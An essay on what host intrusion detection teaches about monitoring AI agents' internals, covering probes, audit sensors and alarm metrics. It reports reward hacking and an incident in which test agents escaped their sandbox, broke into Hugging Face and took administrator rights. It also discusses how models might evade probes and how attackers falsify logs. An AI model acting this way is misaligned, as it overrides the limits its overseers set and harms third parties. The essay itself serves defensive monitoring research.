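# Lessons from host intrusion detection for monitoring the internals of AI agents

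## Host intrusion detection and model monitoring: the basic terms

A host intrusion detector is software that looks for attacks in records of activity on one computer, the host. Researchers have built and tested such detectors since the 1980s. Companies that develop large language models have recently begun to use a similar alarm, a small program that reads the numbers a model computes internally while it runs and flags patterns that suggest harm. Google DeepMind runs such monitors on its Gemini model to catch users who want help with cyberattacks, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Both host detectors and model monitors need a sensor, a way to turn its records into a score, a threshold above which the score counts as an alert, and people or software to act on the alert. Decades of experience with host detectors may therefore hold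 lessons for monitoring models, although the shared vocabulary can hide large differences between the two.

### What a host intrusion detector does

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, define an intrusion as an attempt to undermine the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer or network, or to get around its security facilities. For example, an employee opens a downloaded file that looks like an invoice. The file starts a process (a running program), which reads the file where the operating system keeps its passwords and then opens a network connection to an outside address. The combination of these steps reveals the attack, though each is ordinary on its own. Programs start other programs all day, login software reads the password file, and browsers constantly open connections.

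The process cannot do any of this without help. To open a file, start another program or send data, it must make a request to the operating system, and such a request is a system call. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, gave this as their reason for watching system calls: program code on a disk is unlikely to do damage until it runs, and running programs do their damage through system calls. A simplified record of the example looks like this:

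| Time | Subject | Operation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | browser | writes | invoice file |
| 09:15:30 | desktop | starts, from the invoice file | process 4127 |
| 09:15:31 | process 4127 | reads | password file |
| 09:15:33 | process 4127 | sends data to | outside address |

A trace is a time-ordered record of events from one source; the last two rows of the table are the trace of process 4127. A provenance graph represents the same events as edges between nodes, which are processes, files and network connections. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Threat detection and investigation with system-level provenance graphs*, write each event as the four items in the table's columns. They count a later event as causally dependent on an earlier one if the object of the earlier event is the subject of the later one. This rule establishes only that one event could have influenced another,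 so if a process reads a hundred files and then sends one message, every file is linked to the message.

The graph justifies its overhead when somebody has to investigate. An analyst can follow the edges back from the suspicious connection to process 4127, to the invoice file and to the browser that fetched it (backward tracking), or go forward from the invoice file to everything it may have affected. A detector's quality of attribution is how little work an analyst needs to get from an alert to the cause and extent of an attack.

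A program must also decide whether these events deserve an alert. *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* (Glass-Vanderlan, Iannacone and colleagues, 2018) divides every detector into data collection, conversion of the data into features, and a decision engine, and distinguishes two main types of engine. A misuse detector matches events against known attacks. In the example, an expert might write a rule to flag any process that comes from a downloaded file and reads the password file. An anomaly detector learns only from normal behaviour and flags what deviates from it. It would raise an alarm in the example because no process on this machine had ever read the password file and then contacted an unknown address.

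Misuse detectors raise fairly few false alarms but miss attacks that nobody has described yet. Anomaly detectors can catch new attacks, but they raise many more false alarms because people change their habits and administrators install new software. Such change is called drift, and it can occur in normal behaviour or in the monitored system after a detector has learned what to expect. If an attack is already under way while an anomaly detector is learning, the detector will treat that attack as normal. In 2018 Glass-Vanderlan and colleagues found that misuse detectors dominated in practice, while much of the research went into the alternatives.

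A detector on the host can monitor the state of the system far better than a device on the network could, but an attacker who takes over the machine may be able to mislead the detector or switch it off.

### From system calls to provenance graphs

The earliest work concerned users' habits. *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (Denning, 1986) was based on the hypothesis that anyone who exploits a system's weaknesses will use the system abnormally. Its profiles covered behaviour such as login times, failed passwords and pages printed. Denning also listed innocent reasons for odd behaviour, including new tasks, new skills and typing mistakes.

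Forrest and colleagues shifted attention from users to programs. They recorded the system calls of sendmail, a standard Unix mail program, while it handled 112 test messages, and stored which calls followed which within a short window. More than 1.5 million calls produced about 1,500 entries, so normal behaviour was compact enough to check while the program ran. Several common attacks on sendmail and on a printing program produced sequences that were not in the stored record. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, then collected normal behaviour from a live user environment as well as from artificial tests.

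A short window of calls can't connect events that are far apart. If the employee downloads the invoice on Monday and the process sends the passwords on Thursday, no window of six calls contains both events. Researchers turned to graphs to link such distant events, at first to explain attacks after they had happened. *Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, 2003) presented BackTracker, a program that starts from one suspicious file and works back through the processes and files that could have affected it. King and Chen tested it on real attacks against computers they had set up as bait, and in each case it highlighted the attacker's point of entry.

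Researchers only later began using the graph to raise the alarm in the first place. In 2015 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a four-year programme to make the inner workings of computers visible, and its researchers came to regard the provenance graph as a promising tool. *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (2018) argued for this use on the grounds that an intrusion creates dependencies among data objects that normal operation does not produce. A provenance-based detector is a host intrusion detector that scores parts of such a graph.

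### Agents, activations and probes

A language model takes in text and continues it. An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop. The software around the model gives it a task, and the model writes a request, for example to open a file or search the web. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model continues from there, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Current agents can also write and run code and work with other agents, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

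The model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for every token, a list of often several thousand numbers called the token's activation at that layer. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that appears in much of the research, has 28 layers, so a 1,000-token document yields 28,000 activations. While computing them, the model also mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. An attention weight is a number that measures how much the model draws on an earlier token when it processes a later one.

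A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and outputs a score. To build one, researchers run the model on texts that they have labelled harmful or harmless, save the activations from one layer, usually near the middle, and fit the classifier to the labels. The simplest version in Kramár and colleagues' comparison is linear. For a text of *n* tokens with activations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it computes

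f = (1/n) · (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

where *w* is a vector of learned weights. The probe adds a constant, squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and flags the text if the number exceeds a threshold. Other designs weight some tokens more than others. One of these goes by the name "attention probe", which invites confusion: it learns its own weighting of the tokens and does not read the attention weights of the monitored model.

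In intrusion detection terms, a probe of this sort resembles a misuse detector, not an anomaly detector, because it is trained on labelled examples of harm. Unlike a fixed rule, however, it can generalise beyond its examples.

The main alternative is a text monitor, a language model that reads another model's inputs and outputs and judges them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice. The monitor may review an agent's tool calls, its written reasoning, or both. Text monitors use a lot of compute because a second model has to read everything. A probe uses very little, since the monitored model has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes matched text monitors at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also tested a cascade, in which a detector that uses little compute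 screens everything and passes suspicious or uncertain cases to one that uses more. Sending about 8% of cases on to a text monitor gave a lower error rate than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide.

### Three things a monitor may look for

Host intrusion detectors have a fairly settled target, but monitors of model internals have at least three, only one of which looks much like an intrusion. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) provides a classification that helps distinguish them. It classifies attackers by whether they are allowed to use the computer and whether they are allowed to use the particular data or program. External penetration is an attack by someone without permission to use the computer. Internal penetration is an attack by someone who may use the computer but not the data or program. Misfeasance is the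 abuse of access by someone who has permission for both.

**Instructions planted in material the agent reads.** An attacker hides a command in an email, a web page or the result of a tool call, and an agent working on an honest user's task treats it as an instruction. This is usually called indirect prompt injection. It closely resembles an intrusion because an outsider with no rights on the system gets a trusted component to use its own rights for him, much as the invoice file used the employee's rights. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, makes a distinction that matters for monitoring these attacks. An agent is exposed when its input contains the planted text, and committed when it then makes the unsafe tool call itself. Many exposed agents ignore the instruction, just as many attacks on a host fail.

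**A user who seeks harm.** Someone with a valid account asks the model for help breaking into a company's network. Nobody has broken into the model or taken control of it, and the damage will fall on a third party. In Anderson's terms this is misfeasance, and he expected audit records of it to show no abnormal patterns of reference or login times. Kramár and colleagues face a new form of this difficulty, because requests for help with attacks closely resemble the common and valuable requests of people who defend networks. The classification is less clear when the user relies on a jailbreak, a prompt worded to defeat the model's training to refuse, because getting around a security facility falls under Xu and colleagues' definition.

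**Misbehaviour by the model itself.** The standard example is reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes an extreme case from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. This was an intrusion for Hugging Face, but whoever runs the agents had no intruder to find, so for them the better comparison is a dishonest insider. A model that deliberately evaded its monitor would be worse. Anderson's nearest equivalent is the clandestine user, who controls the machine and can work below the level at which it keeps records. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) treats this case as a question of control, separate from misuse by users.

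These differences affect which ideas can be borrowed from host intrusion detection. Denning's hypothesis that attacks look abnormal is plausible for planted instructions, which pull an agent away from its task. It is much shakier for a model that cheats habitually, because an anomaly detector trained on that model's everyday runs would have learned the cheating as normal. Also, not every deviation is an attack. In *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) proposes an intrusion detector for an agent's messages, tool calls and approvals, and insists that a departure from policy establishes neither compromise nor intent. His proposal is conceptual and includes no detection results.

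### Counting right and wrong alarms

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 agent sessions, 50 of which contain an attack.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 40 true positives | 10 false negatives | 50 |
| Harmless | 95 false positives | 855 true negatives | 950 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. Unlike the other two figures, precision also depends on how rare attacks are. The overall share of correct verdicts is a poor guide, because it is 89.5% here but would be 95% for a detector that never raised an alarm. Precision matters most to the analysts who read the alerts. About seven in ten of these alerts are false, and analysts who receive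 mostly false alarms become slower and less careful, which is called alert fatigue.

All these figures belong to one threshold. Lowering it raises recall and the false-positive rate together, and the curve that plots one against the other is the ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic"). Researchers often report only the area under it, the AUROC. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives its meaning as a formula:

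AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ · Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of a randomly chosen attack and S⁻ is the score of a randomly chosen harmless item. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless items score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the attack has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. But an operator who tolerates no false alarms must set the threshold at 0.5 or above, where the detector catches only one of the two attacks.

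Gao found a drastic case of this gap. His probe read the activations of an agent that had just taken in a planted instruction, and predicted whether the agent would carry it out. It reached an AUROC of 0.922. At the threshold he had fixed in advance for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did something unsafe. (He had wanted at least 40 such cases and treats the evidence as thin for that reason.)

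An AUROC also applies only to the two groups it compares. Sinha trained a probe to separate unsafe runs from all other runs. It separated exposed runs from clean ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but reached only 0.672 at predicting which exposed runs would end in an unsafe call. The perfect score measured how well the probe detected exposure, not how well it detected compromised agents. After training on exposed runs alone, the best probe reached 0.853 at predicting unsafe calls, and a simple classifier of the visible text reached 0.855.

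### When a lesson carries over

Models resemble hosts closely enough for the comparison to be misleading, so for each lesson we need to ask which property of hosts it depends on, whether models share that property, and whether anyone has measured the result on models.

Forrest and colleagues found that a small store of short call sequences can describe a program's normal behaviour. They chose to study privileged system programs partly because these have a limited range of behaviour that stays fairly stable over time, and the lesson for AI agents depends on that property. An agent that only sorts invoices may share it, but one that both books flights and repairs software probably does not. Testing such a detector on models is better evidence than the analogy, since the detector might work on an agent that lacks this property, which would make the property less necessary than it seemed, or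 fail on one that has it. Where nobody has run that test, a shared property makes the lesson only a reasonable hypothesis.

The property may also hold less firmly on hosts than the standard account suggests. Kimm, Mishra and Sekar point out in *Minding the Gap* that provenance from system calls, despite its reputation as the most complete record of what a computer did, can be incomplete or wrong in practice because of missing context and gaps in what the system captures or reports. A model monitor that falls short of the ideal host detector may still compare well with the detectors people actually run.

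## What the sensors record and what they miss

The gaps in host records begin at the sensor, before any detector scores an event. To see where they arise, we can follow one event from the invoice example, process 4127 opening the password file. We can then follow one token through a model in the same way.

### From a system call to a log

To make this system call, process 4127 writes the file's name into its own memory, gives the kernel (the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware) the address of that name, and waits. The kernel copies the name, checks whether the process may open the file, opens it, and returns a number that the process then uses to refer to the file. Different audit sources collect data at different points in this sequence.

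Linux Audit attaches to the system call itself. *Ellipsis* (2022), a study of auditing on machines that must meet strict deadlines, describes how it works. The kernel compares each call with rules that an administrator has written. If a rule matches, the kernel puts a record into a memory buffer and lets the program continue. Background programs later move the records out of the kernel for storage. If records arrive faster than these programs can move them, the buffer overflows and events are lost. Administrators therefore have to be selective about what they audit. Auditing every call of every program "will kill your system", Grubb (2019) warned in *overhead of auditd*, a thread on the Linux Audit mailing list.

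eBPF is a newer mechanism that lets an administrator load small programs into a running kernel, where they run whenever execution reaches a chosen point. The kernel first verifies that each program will finish and cannot corrupt memory. Sekar, Kimm and Aich, in *eAudit*, used eBPF to record 80 kinds of system call. Their small programs copy each call and its arguments into a buffer that belongs to one processor core. Full buffers go to a larger shared buffer, and an ordinary program outside the kernel writes the contents to the log.

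Whole-system provenance capture is meant to record how data flows between all the objects on a machine. CamFlow, a research system of this kind, attaches mainly to the security checks inside the kernel, where Linux decides whether a process may use an object, and builds a graph from the results. It needs a modified kernel, which few operators of production machines would accept.

The Windows kernel and many drivers and applications publish events about their own operation. According to Microsoft, Event Tracing for Windows copies each event into a buffer and passes full buffers to a log file or a live consumer. If the disk is too slow, every buffer can fill up. The next event is then lost, and a counter called EventsLost goes up by one. Analysts can see from the counter that events are missing, but not what those events contained. Microsoft's *About Event Tracing* also lists events larger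 than 64 kilobytes among those that the system loses.

All these sources work at or below the boundary between a program and the kernel, so they share two blind spots. First, if an attacker corrupts a program's own memory, the kernel may have nothing to record until the attacker uses the program to do something else. Second, the sources record operations but mostly leave out content. Sekar and colleagues logged every argument of a call except the data that it read or wrote. Such a log would show that a process read the password file and then sent something to an outside address, but not that it sent the passwords.

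### What a complete record costs

*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) compared several capture systems by counting how many of a known number of events reached the log. In the table, the Linux Audit figures come from Sekar and colleagues, and the eAudit and CamFlow figures come from Houssel and colleagues.

| Source | What it records | Cost | Events lost |
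|---|---|---|---|
| Linux Audit | system calls that match the rules | test programs ran 5 to 8 times slower | none |
| eAudit (uses eBPF) | 80 kinds of system call | 5.9% more processor time on network work, 12% on file work | none |
| CamFlow | security checks in the kernel, as a graph | 55% more processor time on network work, 45% on file work | about 95% on both |
| Event Tracing for Windows | events from the kernel, drivers and applications | low, according to Microsoft's *Instrumenting Your Code with ETW* | when buffers fill up or an event is too large |

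The four graph-building systems that Houssel and colleagues tested, including CamFlow, lost 90 to 100% of events in most of the workloads. CamFlow lost nothing in one test, which started the same small program 50,000 times. eAudit lost no events in any test, but it only writes a stream of system calls, and the graph has to be built afterwards. These were stress tests, and a quiet office computer would lose far less. Still, many provenance-based detectors assume a complete graph, and the graph-building systems seldom produced one under heavy load.

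The results for Linux Audit seem to conflict. Sekar and colleagues found that it lost no records and slowed programs down until it could keep up. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023) reports that it dropped almost all events from a single script that produced them at just 1% of its top speed. Configuration may explain the difference, because a system with a full buffer can only slow the program down or discard records. If it discards records, an attacker can flood it with harmless events and act while it is overwhelmed. If it slows programs down, the operator may switch auditing off during busy hours, as Sekar and colleagues point out, and the attacker can wait for those hours.

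The records also take up a lot of storage. In three minutes, a test that imitates a mail server produced 9 gigabytes of records with Sysdig, a popular capture tool, and 26 gigabytes with Linux Audit. Much of this storage is avoidable, since eAudit needed an average of 17 bytes to record a system call that took Linux Audit 850.

### How an attacker can falsify the record

A record stays in memory for a while before it reaches safe storage. An attacker who takes over the machine in that interval can stop the logging program and destroy every record still in memory, possibly including those of the break-in. To measure how many records could be lost this way, Sekar and colleagues killed a workload at a random moment and counted the records that each system wrote afterwards. Linux Audit still had about 80,000 to 88,000 in memory and CamFlow up to 435,000. Such a backlog can amount to roughly a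 second of activity, which is enough time for an automated attack to do a lot.

Larger batches make logging cheaper but lengthen this window. Suppose a machine has *N* processor cores, each core collects *p* records before passing them on as a batch, and the logging program wakes up after every *w* batches. The largest number of records that can be waiting in memory is

L = (N + w) · p

With 12 cores, 100 records per batch and a wake-up every 8 batches, that makes 2,000 records. The buffering cost per event is

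O = (t_q + t_s / w) / p

where *t_q* is the time needed to pass on a batch and *t_s* the time needed to wake the logging program. If we multiply the two expressions, *p* cancels out. Changing the batch size therefore only trades exposure against cost, whereas the wake-up interval has a best value, *w* = √(*N* · *t_s* / *t_q*), if both matter equally. With this design, eAudit cut the number of exposed records about a hundredfold.

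Attackers can also make a record false from the start. Process 4127 gave the kernel the memory address of a file name, so another part of the same program could overwrite the name after the sensor reads it but before the kernel does. The log would then show the invoice file while the kernel opens the password file. Houssel and colleagues counted 282 of 407 Linux system calls that take at least one such address. Sensors at the kernel's security checks resist this attack much better because the kernel has already copied the name by then. But these checks don't cover every route data can take, and no one has shown that they are enough to build a complete graph. Detectors that rely on the system-call interface have also missed activity that took another path through the kernel.

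### From a token to an activation

Suppose the agent has read a web page that contains the token "password". The serving software, which runs the model on graphics processors (GPUs), looks up a vector for the token and sends it through the layers. Each layer adds two updates to the vector. The first comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the second comes from a small network that processes the result. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Most probes read it, and they can do so between any two layers.

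Developers have to find out by testing which layer a probe should read. The Iris Cyber Probe, a recurrent classifier that Reflection AI trained to detect cyber misuse of its own model Beam-501B, reads the 5,120 numbers that enter layer 26 for each token. The developers tried layers 23, 26 and 30 and kept the one that worked best on validation data, according to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Layer 30 was the better choice for three of the other five probe designs they compared.

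Copying an activation is simple on a small research model but harder on a large one that serves many users. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes the work for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. To save time, the serving software merges tokens from unrelated conversations into one batch, cuts long prompts into pieces, and divides the model among eight GPUs. An activation copied partway through this process can't be matched to its conversation without other records. Goodfire copied activations at the end of a layer, where the GPUs have just combined their partial results, and recorded the conversation and position separately. The rest of the design closely resembles eAudit's. It quickly copies the data into a buffer and queues short notes about what is waiting, and slower programs then write the data to disk.

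Activation logs are larger than host logs. One layer's activations for 3 billion tokens filled about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11 kilobytes per token, about 13 times the size of a Linux Audit record. A live probe avoids this storage because it can score an activation and then discard it. Discarding the data on a host would ruin a later investigation, because the host's past activity can't be rerun. Discarding activations does less harm if the operator has kept the text and the exact version of the model, which can be used to recompute them. Reflection AI reran the original tokens from one recorded session through Beam, and its probes reached the same decision on every request and response.

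### Why attention weights are harder to get

Each layer computes attention several times in parallel, in units called heads. Within a head, the weight that token *i* gives to an earlier token *j* is

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

where *s_ij* measures how well the two tokens match and the sum runs over all tokens up to *i*. The model never needs these weights one by one. It needs only their result, a weighted average of the vectors that the earlier tokens supply. Fast attention code, of which FlashAttention is the best-known example, therefore works through the earlier tokens in blocks and keeps running totals for the top and the bottom of the fraction. The terms for one block exist briefly in the GPU's small on-chip memory until the next block overwrites them, and the full matrix of weights never exists anywhere.

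Not storing attention weights saves a lot of memory. A session of 20,000 tokens contains about 200 million pairs of a token and an earlier one, and each attention head computes a weight for every pair. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with 28 heads each, so a complete record would hold about 157 billion weights, compared with about 2 billion numbers for all the activations between its layers. A monitor that uses attention has to recompute the weights for a few chosen tokens and heads, or run slower code that stores them. It therefore makes more sense to check attention after something else has raised an alarm than to monitor it all the time.

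### Who can read the internals, and at what price

An activation monitor has to run inside the software that serves the model. The model's developer can install one, and so can anyone who hosts a model with open weights. A company that rents a closed model through an API (a service that takes in text and sends back text) can't install one, so it depends on whatever the developer chooses to monitor and report about the internals. It can still run a text monitor on what its agent reads and writes, and install host detectors on the machines where the agent's tools run. Owners of ordinary computers have better access, because Linux and Windows both come with audit sources that any administrator can turn on.

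The best public measurement of how much a probe slows a model comes from tests of the Iris probe. Reflection AI served Beam on four GPUs to between 1 and 64 simultaneous users and held back every token until its score had arrived. With 64 users and the probe on one of the four GPUs, output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. With the probe on a fifth GPU, output fell by only 0.6%, but output per GPU was about 20% lower because the system used five GPUs instead of four. Each figure is an average of two 20-minute runs.

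Even the higher figure is small compared with the overhead of whole-system capture on a host. Most audit systems let the program continue and write the record later, so an overload can cause them to miss events. Reflection AI's setup holds back tokens until their scores arrive, so an overload causes delay instead, which users notice and operators can measure. Releasing tokens before they are scored would shorten the wait, but an agent could then act on a harmful instruction before the alarm, just as a program on a host can act before its events are recorded.

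### What the records mean and whether to trust them

Anyone can look up what a system call does, what its arguments mean, and which errors it may return. There is no such manual for the 5,120 numbers at layer 26 of Beam, so somebody has to fit a tool to them before they can be interpreted. A probe learns a single label from examples, including any mistakes in them. Goodfire used its 3 billion activations to train a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks activations down into directions that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Both tools estimate what the activations represent, unlike an intact audit record, which is a factual account of what the kernel did.

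This advantage of host records is limited because the manual describes what an operation does, not why it was performed. Most hard cases in intrusion detection, such as a read of the password file, depend on that purpose. Activations can carry information about the content and aim of a request, which a system-call log leaves out.

The difference in trust is harder to overcome. The kernel is separate from the programs it records. A process cannot change the kernel's memory without exploiting a flaw, so records that reached safe storage before a break-in are usually reliable. In a model, the network that chooses the next action also computes the activations that the probe reads. The probe runs outside the model, so the model cannot directly delete a score. But it could come to represent a harmful plan in a form that the probe never learned to recognise, either as a side effect of training or,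 in the worst case, on purpose. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* leaves open whether probes can resist deliberate evasion, especially when developers also use the probes' scores for training.

An application log, which a program writes about itself, is therefore a closer match for activations than a kernel log is. Activations may be harder to falsify, though. A malicious program can write anything in its log without affecting the rest of its work, while a model needs its activations to do its work and may not be able to disguise them without performing worse. Experiments are needed to determine how much protection this gives.

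### Monitoring that was not running

All of this assumes the sensor is turned on. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows what can happen when it isn't. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access. They could reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages. From 8 July they exploited flaws in it to get onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

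OpenAI's conventional security tools did raise alerts. On 27 June, one of them detected a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to the agents, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, another alert came after the agents' traffic brought down Artifactory. Responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of the service, took it offline and fixed what they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July. The alert that exposed the agents came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, and concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network.

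*Do AI Models Want to Be Monitored?* confirms that no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning during the affected tests. OpenAI already had a monitor that reads a model's written chain of thought and its tool calls, but had used it mainly on internal coding work and not on research workloads. OpenAI says the system it has since deployed would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

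This is a company's judgement about what might have happened, and it concerns a system that OpenAI revised after learning what the agents had done. People would also have had to act on the page, and in June people looked at an alert about the same kind of test and let the test continue. The claim is still plausible, because the agents spent days passing each other notes and stolen credentials. However, it is not evidence for probes, because the monitor reads text.

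The gap in monitoring arose partly because OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block dangerous requests. That decision was sensible, since a test of hacking skill is worthless if the model isn't allowed to hack. But an operator can keep recording after it stops blocking, and records are especially important when testing dangerous abilities. OpenAI now aims to monitor the reasoning in every workload that connects a model to tools, and it is adding sensors on the hosts. Those sensors will need protection too, because the agents obtained administrator rights over a cluster of OpenAI's research machines on 19 July.

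Wider coverage also helps less if the sensor gets worse. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* argues that reading the chain of thought is much less effective on OpenAI's newer Astra model than on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, because Astra can do more without writing down its reasoning. This strengthens the case for reading activations, provided that probes lose less effectiveness on such models.

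A detector is no better than the coverage and completeness of its sensor, and this is as true for models as it is for hosts. Model monitoring lacks the reassurance of a sensor that is separate from the system it monitors, because the model computes the signal that its monitor reads.

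## Scoring a stream of events: system calls and activations

A detector has to turn a sensor's thousands of events, almost all of them ordinary, into a score. Its designer must decide what to compare each small piece of the record with and how to combine the results into a score for the whole record. An early method for system calls shows both decisions in their simplest form.

### Counting unseen windows

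Forrest and colleagues ignored the arguments of system calls and kept only their order. Suppose a program makes these calls in a normal run (mmap maps a file into the program's memory):

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap

A window of three calls slides along the run one call at a time. It stops at five positions, but the last window repeats the first, so the detector stores four:

- open, read, mmap
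- read, mmap, mmap
- mmap, mmap, open
- mmap, open, read

Later the same program makes these calls:

open, read, mmap, open, read, mmap

Three of this run's four windows are in the store. The second, "read, mmap, open", is not, so 25% of the windows are unseen. Each call and each pair of neighbouring calls in the new run is familiar, so detecting the change requires a window of at least three calls.

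Hofmeyr and colleagues stored whole windows in this way, though theirs were ten calls long. The original 1996 method stored pairs instead. For each call, it recorded which calls had followed it one place later, two places later, and so on. With the same window of three, the new run contains nine such pairs, one of which had not occurred before (an "open" two places after a "read"). Storing pairs is slightly more lenient, because it accepts a window that never occurred as a whole if each of its pairs occurred somewhere.

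Neither a count nor a percentage of unseen windows is a good final score. The count keeps growing while a program runs, and the percentage shrinks if a short attack sits inside a long run. In one attack on the mail program sendmail, only 0.3% of the pairs were unfamiliar. Hofmeyr and colleagues therefore preferred to measure how strange the strangest window was:

d_min(u) = the smallest number of positions in which window u differs from any stored window

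S = (the largest d_min in the run) / k

where *k* is the length of the window. In the example, "read, mmap, open" differs from "read, mmap, mmap" in one position, so S = 1/3. Most of the successful attacks they tested scored between 0.5 and 0.7, which means that at least half of the calls in the strangest window were out of place. The sendmail attack that had been hard to see in the percentages scored as low as 0.2 in some runs.

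To count false alarms, the researchers recorded the print program lpr on 77 computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for two weeks. They built the store from 700 print jobs and set the threshold just low enough to catch the one attack they had. The detector then raised about one false alarm per 100 jobs, or two a day. Doubling the number of jobs in the store halved that rate. Some of these alarms were useful because they came from real faults, such as a machine that lacked the file it needed to reach the printer. Because the researchers tested only one attack, the experiment gives very little evidence about how many attacks the method would miss.

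Forrest and colleagues explained that such a simple method could work because a program's code does not change while it runs, and its system calls sit at fixed places in that code. Branches and loops change the overall order of the calls but leave the short-range order mostly intact. An attack that makes the program execute new code, or pushes it into a rare error path, breaks that short-range order. The method would miss attacks that leave the program on its usual path, such as logging in with a stolen password or grabbing a file in the moment before the program restricts access to it.

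### What later sequence models added

A store of windows can tell seen from unseen but not common from rare. Forrest and colleagues already suggested using expected frequencies, and later researchers did so by treating system calls as words in a language. A language model of this kind predicts each call from the calls before it. It can score a run of *n* calls by its average surprise:

score = −(1/n) · Σ log p(cₜ | c₁, …, cₜ₋₁)

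A call that the model assigned a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one assigned 0.001 adds about 6.9.

*LSTM-Based System-Call Language Modeling and Robust Ensemble Method* (2016) used an LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory from one event to the next, so it could relate a call to others well outside a fixed window. The method also combined many weak detectors into one to reduce false alarms. According to the review *NLP Methods in Host-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), simpler networks with memory later came close to the best results with much less training time. But *Language Models for Novelty Detection in System Call Traces* (2023) notes that LSTM language models can't link events more than about 200 to 400 tokens apart, and argues for the Transformer, which compares every pair of events directly. The large language models behind AI agents use the same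 architecture.

Each of these steps let the detector catch more but made its alarms harder to explain. An analyst can inspect a window that never appeared in the training data, but can learn much less from a neural network's low probability. Hofmeyr and colleagues left out probabilities because system programs are so orderly that probabilities seemed unnecessary, but they expected that less orderly data, such as user behaviour, might need them. An agent that takes on any task its user thinks of is closer to a user than to a print program, so monitoring it may need probabilities too.

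### From one token to a whole text

A linear probe scores a single token with the formula

score = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

As before, *x* is the token's activation and *w* is the learned weights, while *b* is the constant that the probe adds. The logit is *z* = w·x + b, which can take any value. For example, if the activation has only two numbers, x = (1.5, 0.5), and w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the logit is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the score is 0.82.

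An agent session contains thousands of tokens, so the probe produces thousands of logits, and the developer has to choose a rule for combining them:

- **Mean.** Average all the logits.
- **Maximum.** Take the highest logit.
- **Sliding-window mean.** Average the last *K* logits at each token, and flag the text if any of these averages crosses the threshold.
- **Learned attention.** Take a weighted average in which the probe has learned which tokens should count.
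- **Recurrence.** Keep a small memory and update it at each token.

We can compare the first three on two hypothetical texts of 1,000 tokens each. In the harmless text, every logit is −3 except for one outlier of +5. In the harmful text, 16 consecutive tokens have a logit of +2 and the rest have −3.

| Rule | Harmless text with one spike | Harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Maximum | 0.99 | 0.88 |
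| Sliding-window mean, K = 16 | 0.08 | 0.88 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the mean misses the harmful text because 984 ordinary tokens outweigh the other 16. The maximum flags both texts and gives the harmless one the higher score. The windowed mean flags only the harmful text. In the harmless text, the spike shares its window with 15 ordinary tokens, so the window's mean is (5 − 15 · 3) / 16 = −2.5.

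Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used a window of 16 tokens to train probes that protect Anthropic's Claude models against jailbreaks, and they gave the same reason: without averaging, one token with a freakishly high value could flag a whole exchange. In use they replace the window with a running average,

mₜ = (1 − a) · mₜ₋₁ + a · zₜ

where *a* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The serving software then has to remember only one number per conversation instead of the last 16.

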